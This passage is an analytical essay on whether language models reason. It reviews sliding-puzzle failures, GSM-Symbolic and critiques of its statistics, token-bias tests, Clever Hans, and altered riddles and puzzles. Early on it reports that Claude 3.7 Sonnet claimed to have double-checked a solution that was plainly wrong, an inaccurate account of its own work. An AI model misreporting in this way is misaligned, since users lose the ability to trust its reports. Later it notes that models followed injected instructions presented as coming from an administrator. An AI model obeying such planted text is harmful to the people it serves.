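Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, argues that a few failures can show more than this if they are surprising given everything else the system can do. In his main example, several models had to slide six pieces around a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have double-checked its solution, but its pieces vanished and reappeared between moves. Other models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid. Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method,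 then wrote and ran a program that found the shortest solution, which takes 15 moves.

Sotala expects that a little training would fix each of these failures. But all the training the models had already received didn't carry over to puzzles this simple, which makes him doubt that they could cope with anything really new. He says that later success on his examples would give him "zero evidence" that models were approaching general intelligence, because developers might simply have trained them on those examples.

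The emphasis on surprise fits the Bayesian calculation. A surprising failure is one that a capable system would rarely produce, and the 5% figure expressed how rarely. But our surprise comes mostly from experience with people. Someone who can write a program can normally keep track of six pieces on a grid, but that may not be true of a system that works in text. One commenter on the post attempted the puzzle in plain text, without drawings or copying and pasting. He found a 15-move solution after several mistakes and was only 80% sure of it. Another commenter compared the failures to optical illusions and said they baffle us only because they occur in text and people don't share them. If either of them has a point, 5% is too low for this puzzle.

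Sotala is right about later success on his own examples, but his argument doesn't extend to new puzzles of the same kind. If failing an item is evidence against a general procedure, passing it must be evidence for one, because a system with a general procedure is more likely to pass (95% against 40%, on the earlier numbers). Once an item has been published, however, developers may have trained on it, so both kinds of system will probably pass and a pass is very weak evidence. If our confidence in a general procedure stood at 25%, success on one new puzzle should raise it to 44%, and success on three independent ones to about 82%.

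A commenter gave the sliding puzzle to OpenAI's o3, which solved it by writing a search program. o3 came out within days of the post, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it on this puzzle, so the usual reason for discounting a later success didn't apply. It was only one puzzle, but Sotala had complained that models didn't choose the right method without prompting, and o3 chose it unprompted. Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, and after a discussion in the comments he lowered this to 30% at most.

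### Research mathematics and the prior

Sotala also predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks, including mathematical ones, while producing few novel results. By 2026, language models were contributing to research-level mathematics. That counts against the prediction, although mathematics is the field where developers can most easily generate problems and check answers automatically.

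These results matter to the dispute because they change the prior, the confidence we have before seeing a failure. A model can't recall the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, though it may recall many of the techniques. If such results raise the odds that a model has a general procedure for school arithmetic from 4:1 to 40:1, the probability that it has one after the same failure with Priyanka is 77% instead of 25%. Someone who accepts the higher odds can reasonably look for an auxiliary factor before concluding that the model lacks the procedure.

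It is harder to say how much published successes should raise the odds. They are selected just as shared failures are, since people rarely announce the theorems a model failed to prove, so they are better evidence that a model can do mathematics than that it generally does. The model that produced them may also have used far more computation than an ordinary chatbot, and the results are weak evidence about small models. A model that is good at hard problems may also still fail easy ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 58.8% on the question about Alice's friends in the same comparison, although contamination may have helped it with the competition problems.

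The higher odds also apply more to some questions than others. A theorem and the apple problem both state their assumptions, but the car-wash question leaves out the fact that decides the answer. A model could be very good at working from stated assumptions and still not notice that the car has to come along.

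## What a pattern of failures under irrelevant changes shows

One viral question about a car wash can't show how widespread a weakness is or what causes it. To find out, researchers test a model on many pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. Psychologists used this method on people and animals long before language models existed.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans could apparently add, handle fractions and work out dates. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission that examined him found no trickery.

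Hans may have been able to do arithmetic, or he may have tapped until he noticed a cue in the questioner's behaviour. His successes fitted both explanations, because the people who questioned him knew the answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst therefore looked for a change that would affect the horse's answers only if he was reading people. Von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans was right in three of 31 trials. When the men repeated the trials knowing the total, he was right in 29 of 31.

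Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that people bent forward slightly after asking a question and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. He could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose.

The experiments settled the matter because Hans's score collapsed and because Pfungst found the cue and could control it. If Hans's score had dropped only from 29 correct answers to 20, Pfungst could have concluded that cues helped on some trials, but not that Hans was unable to add. Many of the drops researchers have measured in language models look more like this hypothetical drop than Hans's actual collapse.

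### GSM-Symbolic

A model could solve the familiar problem about Maya's apples either by recall or by a general procedure. Only a model that relies on recall should have trouble when the names and numbers are new. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and gave each template rules that kept the problems sensible, such as requiring numbers that divide evenly. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems.

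They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, with eight worked examples in each prompt. In a further test, they added a clause with a number that wasn't needed to solve the problem. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Idle clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
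| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

When only the names changed, average scores stayed close to those on the original problems, though scores still varied from set to set. Changing the numbers lowered the averages more, and changing both the names and the numbers lowered them further.

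The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some models still did badly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, which should have made the right steps obvious.

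Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that required extra steps, such as a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell steeply for most models, though o1-preview stayed above 92%. These changes are not irrelevant, because a longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake, but the researchers count the drop as evidence against genuine reasoning too.

GSM-Symbolic hypothesised that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The results of changing names and numbers hardly support this for the strongest models, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points and o1-mini's rose slightly. For those two models, the evidence for the hypothesis comes almost entirely from the problems with irrelevant clauses added.

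### Sampling error and larger numbers

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new sets. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it may seem, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than the versions made from them, nearly every model would have done better on them even without contamination.

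Luck could also have raised a model's score on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, while its scores on the new sets averaged 82.1, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new sets differs from 88, treating 88 as exact. An average of 50 sets is precise to within about a point, so even a small gap would count as significant. If one of the new sets had replaced the originals, the same test would have found its score significantly different from the rest roughly three times in four. It is more useful to compare 88 with the scores on individual new sets. About one set in 25 would score that high, which is suggestive but far from conclusive for a single model.

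Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticised Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue that the comparison needs a test that allows for sampling error on both sides. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a true reasoner who can solve a problem will also solve every version with new names, so there should be no variation to allow for. In a footnote they accept that people's performance varies too, but they believe it varies only very slightly on problems this simple. They give no measurements of people to support this.

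*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* compares each problem with its own variants and accounts for some problems being harder than others. Eight of 20 open models showed a statistically significant change when tested individually. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real for some models. But most of the 20 drops or gains could have been due to chance. The reanalysis also left out the OpenAI models and the problems with irrelevant clauses added.

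It also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After allowing for this, half the remaining cases were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the equations in the answers of one model, Gemma2-9b-it, which got 98.9% right on the originals and 98.3% on the new versions. They consider this difference too small to matter. However, a solution usually contains several equations. If it contains four, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 4.3% to 6.6%. Arithmetic errors could then account for about two of the eight points this model lost.

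### The idle clauses, tested again

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new test of idle clauses on Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple had not released its problems with idle clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. With all 945 usable clauses included, the drops in accuracy were similar to those in the original study.

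GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses by whether a reasonable solver might think they affected the answer. It judged only 117 truly irrelevant. On problems with those clauses, the three models' scores fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's recovery suggests that many of its original failures came from clauses that seemed to matter. Two years of progress can't explain the recovery, because the GPT-4o version was the same as before.

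However, the filter may also have removed clauses that were not ambiguous. One rejected clause mentioned that some items "last month" had been on sale for €12 each. Most careful readers would ignore last month's price unless the question asked about it. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have rejected the ones that mislead language models. When Claude Opus 4.6 applied a looser standard, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. That is reassuring, but giving the rejected problems to people would be a better check.

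Ambiguity also doesn't explain every failure from 2024. In one of the original problems, Liam buys school supplies at prices given in the present tense. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took 10% off and answered with last year's total, a reading that the word "now" makes hard to justify.

### Linda and Bob

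Averages can hide changes in individual items. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, instead counted how often a model solved one member of a pair and failed the other. They mainly used the conjunction problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. In this problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but many people find it tempting.

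The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model might have learned to associate the name "Linda" with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues gave nine models 500 new conjunction problems, each preceded in the prompt by one solved example about either Linda or a man called Bob.

| Model | Solved only after the Linda example | Solved only after the Bob example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
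| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 64 | 22 |

Some of these effects are large. For Llama 3 70B, switching from Linda to Bob lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly, but it did when asked to reason step by step.

But the two examples differ in more than a name. Bob is a 29-year-old cyclist who studied environmental science and may work for a renewable energy company. In the versions printed in the paper's appendix, the correct answer is the first option for Linda and the second for Bob. A model that copied the position of the correct answer, or learned more from a clearer example, could produce the same pattern even if the name Linda had no effect. Pfungst, by contrast, changed only what the questioner knew. Replacing "Linda" with "Bob" and leaving the rest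 alone would be a much better test of the name.

In other experiments, a change that hurt one model helped another. When researchers attributed the premises of logic problems to reputable news organisations and universities, GPT-4o failed 63 of 200 problems that it had solved before and newly solved only two. Llama 3 8B newly solved 46 and failed two that it had solved before. Both models evidently responded to the names, but they had learned different things about them.

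### What the null hypothesis requires

Jiang and colleagues define a genuine reasoner as one whose mistakes are random and equally likely in either version of a problem. Over many pairs of problems, such a reasoner should lose about as many correct answers as it gains when the wording changes. This is their null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. If the losses and gains are too unequal to be plausibly due to chance, they conclude that the model is relying on particular words.

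A system can satisfy this null hypothesis without reasoning. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will lose and gain correct answers about equally often between the two versions of the problems. A program that always answers "yes" will never lose or gain any. In one experiment with 200 pairs of logic problems, Llama 2 70B had no losses or gains, which could mean that it reasoned perfectly or that it always gave the same answer. The test can detect sensitivity to wording, but passing it is not evidence of reasoning unless the model also gets most of the problems right.

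The requirement is also too strict for real reasoners. Suppose we give a model 200 problems, each once in its original form and once with an irrelevant change.

| | Changed form right | Changed form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original form right** | 160 | 24 |
| **Original form wrong** | 6 | 10 |

The model solves 184 of the originals (92%) and 166 of the changed problems (83%). McNemar's test sets aside the 170 pairs with the same result in both forms and compares the 24 losses with the six gains:

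(24 − 6)² ÷ (24 + 6) = 10.8

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value this high would occur about once in a thousand experiments. By the standard of Jiang and colleagues, who report the square root of this statistic, the model is not a genuine reasoner. Yet it still solved the altered versions of 160 (87%) of the 184 problems it had solved in their original form.

With more data, much smaller effects become statistically significant. Suppose a very steady model is tested on 100,000 pairs and has 1,200 losses and 1,000 gains. Its accuracy has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, which no user would notice, but McNemar's statistic is 18.2. This is stronger evidence that wording matters than the smaller experiment gave, even though the effect is much smaller. With enough pairs, the test will give a significant result for any system whose accuracy depends even slightly on wording, which very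 probably includes every person. Significance shows only that an effect exists, so we also need to know its size.

Jiang and colleagues draw a similarly broad conclusion from uneven results. In another experiment, they replaced the tempting detail in a conjunction problem with an irrelevant one. With no worked examples, GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 problems only in the version with the irrelevant detail, and five only in the version with the tempting one. With three worked examples, it solved nearly every problem in both versions, and its success differed between versions on only one problem. They hold that the failures in other conditions are enough to show that models are not yet genuine reasoners. A defender could say that GPT-4o had the ability and needed a prompt that brought it out. Neither conclusion is safe, because the three examples may simply have taught the model to pick the shorter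 option.

### Asking the same question twice

Some of the 24 losses in the example may come from sampling rather than the change. To estimate how many, the experimenter should run the model on each original problem a second time. If eight of the 184 successes become failures on the second run, and eight of the 16 failures become successes, then repetition alone would produce about eight of the 24 losses, and the change accounts for about 16.

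The baseline matters most when a researcher keeps only the problems a model has solved and then changes the names. If the model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, whatever the names, its score will fall from 100% to about 90%, but it would fall just as much if the model were retested with the original names.

Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by running every model except the two o1 models at a temperature of zero. That setting makes a model look steadier than it is, since its preference for the right answer may be so slight that any change reverses it, as an extra space did in Ullman's test. For models tested this way, a better baseline is a change that nobody expects to matter, such as a different line break. If new names turn no more right answers wrong than a line break does, the names themselves aren't the problem.

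### How much of the success a drop explains

If the change caused the model to fail 16 of the 184 problems it originally solved, its success on those 16 depended on some surface feature of the problem. This doesn't mean that its success on the other 168 did.

Some answers that stay correct after a change aren't safe evidence of a general procedure either, because a stored template would also work with new names. So the size of a drop in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the feature that changed, and is a poor estimate of its reliance on surface features in general.

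The size of the drop still helps to separate explanations. If Phi-3.5-mini had simply memorised the answers to GSM8K, changing the numbers should have ruined its score, much as Pfungst's control ruined Hans's. Its score fell only from 88% to about 82%, so stored answers may explain some of its successes but can't explain most of them.

It also matters which problems the model loses. If all 16 losses involve percentages, the model may lack a general procedure for percentages and have relied on familiar examples, while its work on the other problems is sound. If the losses are scattered among all kinds of problem, the model more likely has a fault that affects every kind a little. We can't distinguish these cases from an overall score or a single striking failure.

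### Success that could easily have been failure

Some philosophers would say that a model's correct answers are worth less if changing a name in the question could have made them wrong. They can appeal to the safety condition on knowledge, which requires a belief to be true in every nearby possible situation in which the person still holds it. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 at 8:14 has a true belief but doesn't know what time it is. If she had looked a few minutes later, she would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong.

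Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this condition to software that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. In his example, the program has learned from images in which the space above a patient's shoulders happened to correlate with infection. He argues that even if the program is usually right, a doctor who relies on it doesn't know that a diagnosis is correct, because the diagnosis depends on how the patient was positioned, and a slightly different image could have produced a mistake.

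The definition needs a small adjustment for arithmetic. Given the numbers in the apple problem, 33 could not have been the wrong answer, so a belief in it is trivially safe. Epistemologists commonly handle this by also considering other beliefs that the same method could have produced. Someone who accepts every answer the model gives could easily have been given the problem about Priyanka, and would then have believed a wrong answer. Under the adjusted definition, this person doesn't know that Maya has 33 apples left, even though the belief is correct.

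This is a good reason for a hospital to care about small drops in accuracy, but Vandenburgh's subject is what a system's users know, which is a separate question from whether the system reasons. A nervous student may reason correctly through a proof on a day when she could easily have made a mistake, and a pocket calculator gives very safe answers without reasoning about anything. If we apply the condition to the model itself, its lucky successes may fall short of knowledge, but they could still come from reasoning that a distraction would have disrupted.

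### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent results vary greatly with the kind of change as well as the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote changed versions with up to five degrees of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth, leaving 4,473. Six kinds of change kept the correct answer the same. They included paraphrases, spelling mistakes, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and instructions that conflicted with the task.

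The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except that problems with more heavily changed text count for more.

| Version | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling mistakes and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
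| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first five kinds of change made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini lost more than 20 points when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or extra background, although rewording hardly affected it. Phi4-mini, a small open model, coped with extra text but did badly with misspelled words. A single robustness score would hide these differences, and so would the claim that language models fail when the wording changes.

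Conflicting instructions worsened all four models' performance, but these failures are weaker evidence about reasoning. Some of the added sentences were instructions to ignore part of the problem, or were presented as coming from an administrator. A model that can do the sum may still fail because it followed the wrong instructions.

Golsefid's seventh family made the problems unanswerable, so the right response was to object. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time. This failure to notice a relevant change is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that irrelevant changes affect the models' answers.

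Small differences in the table mean little. The checks rejected different numbers of problems in each family, so the families may differ in difficulty. This could be why Phi4-mini appears to improve with extra background. Language models also did much of the checking, and Golsefid recommends comparing their judgements with people's.

Researchers have run only some of these tests on the newest models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested idle clauses on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, but did not test paraphrases or spelling mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did well with the filtered idle clauses and lost only 1.3 points in the test of new names and numbers described earlier. None of the four models Golsefid tested came out in 2026. Jiang and colleagues tested no reasoning models and nothing newer than GPT-4o, so the large effects in the Linda and Bob examples were measured on models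 from 2024 and earlier.

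## Altered puzzles that get the familiar answer

Giving the familiar answer to a puzzle whose correct answer has changed is the opposite mistake from failing after an irrelevant change. The model that answered 19 for Priyanka was too sensitive to the wording, because the name affected its answer, whereas a model that still answers 33 when Maya gets nine apples from her neighbour isn't sensitive enough.

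GPT-3.5 failed in this second way on Ullman's altered stories, and when a model keeps giving the familiar answer, recall is the obvious suspect.

### A car behind door 1

In the standard Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. He then lets you switch to the remaining door, and switching wins the car two times in three.

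One altered version of the Monty Hall problem adds that you know the car is always behind door 1. You pick door 1, the host opens door 3, and he offers you door 2. You should keep your door. In 2023, one user reported that GPT-4 got this question wrong every time. But when told to think step by step, it noted that the car was always behind door 1 and advised against switching. The test was informal, but the question is a good one because the change makes the puzzle much easier and leaves no doubt about the answer.

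*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) used a subtler version. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but you want the "golden" sheep, which only you can recognise. After you choose a door, the host opens one of the other two that hides a sheep, picking at random if both do. You see that it is the ordinary sheep.

| Your door hides | Chance of this | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
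|---|---|---|---|
| The golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The golden sheep is behind your own door with probability 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so you should stay. Several of the models tested said to switch. The models were recent, and the best of them, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on Avena and colleagues' 20 counterintuitive problems. But a wrong answer is weaker evidence of recall here than when the car is known to be behind door 1, because someone who had never heard of Monty Hall could easily miscalculate the probability.

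### The surgeon

A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The traditional answer to this riddle is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, though the surgeon could equally be his other father. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models reliably answered "his mother", and still gave that answer in versions where the mother had died in the crash or the wording stressed that the surgeon was a man.

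The version with the dead mother isn't a perfect test, because a boy can have two mothers. The simplest answer is now that the surgeon is his father, but "his other mother" is also correct. In a version that identifies the surgeon as a man, the answer "his mother" contradicts the riddle.

The familiar answer is hard to defend on the grounds that the model took the change for a typing error and answered the riddle the user probably meant. People do misquote riddles, but a helpful reader who suspected a mistake would normally mention it, and a user is unlikely to stress by accident that the surgeon is a man.

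### Puzzles made trivial

To find out how common these failures are, Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) and edited each as little as possible to make its answer obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the colours would both have to reach zero, making the difference between their numbers zero, but each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by zero or three, and none of the starting differences is a multiple of three. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon.

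Four people marked the answers and looked for material that the model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution. The last column below is calculated from their counts, which exclude DeepSeek-R1 and o3 because those models often gave only a final answer.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivialised puzzles | Share of wrong answers to trivialised puzzles that contained material from the original |
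|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 74% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 83% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | – |

On 22 of the 97 trivialised puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer by copying the original solution almost exactly. Its answer to the chameleon puzzle was right but badly argued. It repeated the reasoning about remainders, found that the usual contradiction didn't arise, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon, but it didn't show how.

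Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the trivialised puzzles in new settings with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%, although o3's gain amounts to only about three puzzles.

The new settings suggest that familiar wording caused some of the failures, but perhaps fewer than the table implies. o1 still missed 41% of problems that were supposed to be obvious and no longer looked like famous puzzles. It may have recognised the old puzzles in their new settings, or it may have had other difficulties, and the leftover material sometimes resulted from those difficulties rather than causing the failures. Some of the problems may also be less obvious than intended.

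In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand, changing numbers, constraints or other details so that each had a new answer. In one, a man has to measure out four litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly four. They describe accuracy on the unaltered puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, o3 got 89 of 149 right (60%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 87, Claude Sonnet 4 81 and GPT-4o 44. Five open models got between 33 and 74. The best of these, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, got 30 more right than GPT-4o. People marked GPT-4o's answers and a program probably marked Qwen's, but the program agreed with people about 96% of the time, so marking can't explain much of the gap. Perhaps GPT-4o did worse partly because it had learned the originals better.

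The researchers also used an automated classifier to sort the steps in the open models' chains of thought. About half were logically sound, and between a quarter and a third drew a false conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were relying on too little evidence and assuming things that weren't in the puzzle. These proportions are rough, because the classifier matched human judgements only 71% of the time.

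Not every failure in this set is clearly the model's fault. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is that the probability of a head-on collision is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, where each ant chooses its direction at random. But nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed, and one model's response explicitly interpreted the odd wording as "randomly pick a direction". In another variant, a condemned man may choose a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days, instead of the original three years. One model's response recommended the lions because they would be dead or very weak by now. Lions can easily go three days without food, so the response seems to reuse the old solution even though it doesn't fit the new number.

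### Riddles without a trick

Most of these models are from 2024 and early 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including several released in 2026, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay. A hundred people answered some of the same questions.

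The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The second column shows how often the continuation came very close to the real text.

| | Riddles continued almost word for word | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
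| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

So the failure persisted into 2026, at least for models answering without an extended reasoning mode. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. People looked for a trick in the same questions only 11.6% of the time, which weakens the excuse that a question like "What do you call a fly with wings?" sounds like the start of a joke. The marking was also lenient, since it accepted inventive answers that made sense, such as that the cowboy's horse might be called Sunday in the version where he leaves on Monday.

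The comparison with people has a different weakness, since their 80.5% doesn't measure how often someone who knows the original riddle by heart would fall for the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and people's low score on the genuine riddles suggests that few of the others had learned an answer that could mislead them.

### Where the familiar answer comes from

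The usual explanation is that a famous puzzle appears on thousands of web pages, nearly always followed by the same solution, so a model learns to give that solution a high probability after similar text. When an edit changes only a few words, the model has to give those words enough weight to overcome the rest of the text, which still matches the original. Malek and colleagues connect their results to *Embers of Autoregression*, which found that models' accuracy depends heavily on how likely the task, the question and the answer are to appear in training data.

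The test of continuing riddles supports this explanation more directly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. For a model with an otherwise even chance of getting each right, remembering the riddle better by one standard deviation raised its chance on the original to about 59% and lowered its chance on the altered one to about 43%. Poor reasoning alone should hurt performance on both.

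But a model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always repeat the familiar answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same share of riddles, yet Gemini got 86.0% of the altered ones right and Claude only 34.6%. Something in Gemini's training or processing evidently kept it from giving the stored answer when that answer didn't apply.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is statistically sound, because most questions that look like riddles have one. Their reply, that the models still failed to check whether this question had one, seems right. A high prior is a good reason to suspect a trick, but a reasoner should revise that prior after reading the altered riddle, which states plainly that the cowboy left on Monday.

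### Repair by a hint

GPT-4 answered the altered Monty Hall question correctly once it was told to think step by step. That instruction contained no information about the car or the doors, so the model could already solve the puzzle, including finding the sentence that determines the answer. Its first, wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that it lacked a general procedure. A reminder that the car is behind door 1 would have made a worse test, because the model would not have had to find that detail itself.

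Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make a similar distinction for errors about facts. They call a confident error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some rewording, general instruction or sampling setting that adds no information. If no such change works, they call it a confabulation. By this test, GPT-4's error about the doors resembles a semantic illusion. But the test is lenient, because one correct answer is enough, and a model could guess correctly when a question has only two or three possible answers.

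Hints can also mislead models. Avena and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms when they added a wrong answer to their problems as the user's own opinion, and by 34% when they supported the wrong answer with an argument written by another model. If models follow wrong suggestions this readily, a correct answer after a pointed hint may show only that the model followed the hint.

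The critic replies that the model didn't notice it needed to think until someone told it to. Outside a test, nobody is there to tell it, and a user who knew which sentence mattered wouldn't need to ask. Fascendini and colleagues treat choosing a strategy to suit the problem as a core part of flexible reasoning. They cite a study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell questions that need an inventive answer from ones they could take literally, so people have to acquire this skill too.

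Whether noticing the change to a puzzle is part of reasoning depends on the account of reasoning. On Boghossian's account, someone who recites "switch" from memory hasn't drawn any conclusion from the sentence about door 1, so she hasn't reasoned badly from it, though she may be able to reason from it. If reasoning is having a general procedure, the model may have one for such puzzles and fail to use it, as a student can know how to multiply and still copy down last week's answer. But if the dispute is over whether the model can work out what a story calls for, noticing the change is most of what the model has to do.

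This defence is harder to make for reasoning models, which write out their steps without being told. If GPT-4 failed only because it answered too quickly, these models should almost never fail in the same way. o3 did do better than GPT-4o on the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, solving 48 that GPT-4o missed and missing only three that GPT-4o solved, but it is also a newer model, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. o3 still failed 40% of that set and 26% of the trivialised puzzles. A lack of steps is a poor explanation for those failures, because o3 had plenty of opportunity to notice the change.

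More explicit instructions helped only a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the problem twice, list what was given, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. They also told the models not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points for the five open models, and by roughly 10% for the closed ones. The best open model, Qwen, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. So for many of these puzzles, the defender can't point to a general instruction that would have produced the right answer.

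### The Moses illusion

People make a mistake that looks much like this one. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they would correctly name Noah if asked who built the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a similar question about Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. Many people don't notice if the question calls him a cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse, which is less like a dog. One explanation is that people check a question against memory only for a rough match. People in the studies behind these questions missed errors even though they knew some questions contained them and could answer "wrong", so a general warning doesn't eliminate the problem in people either.

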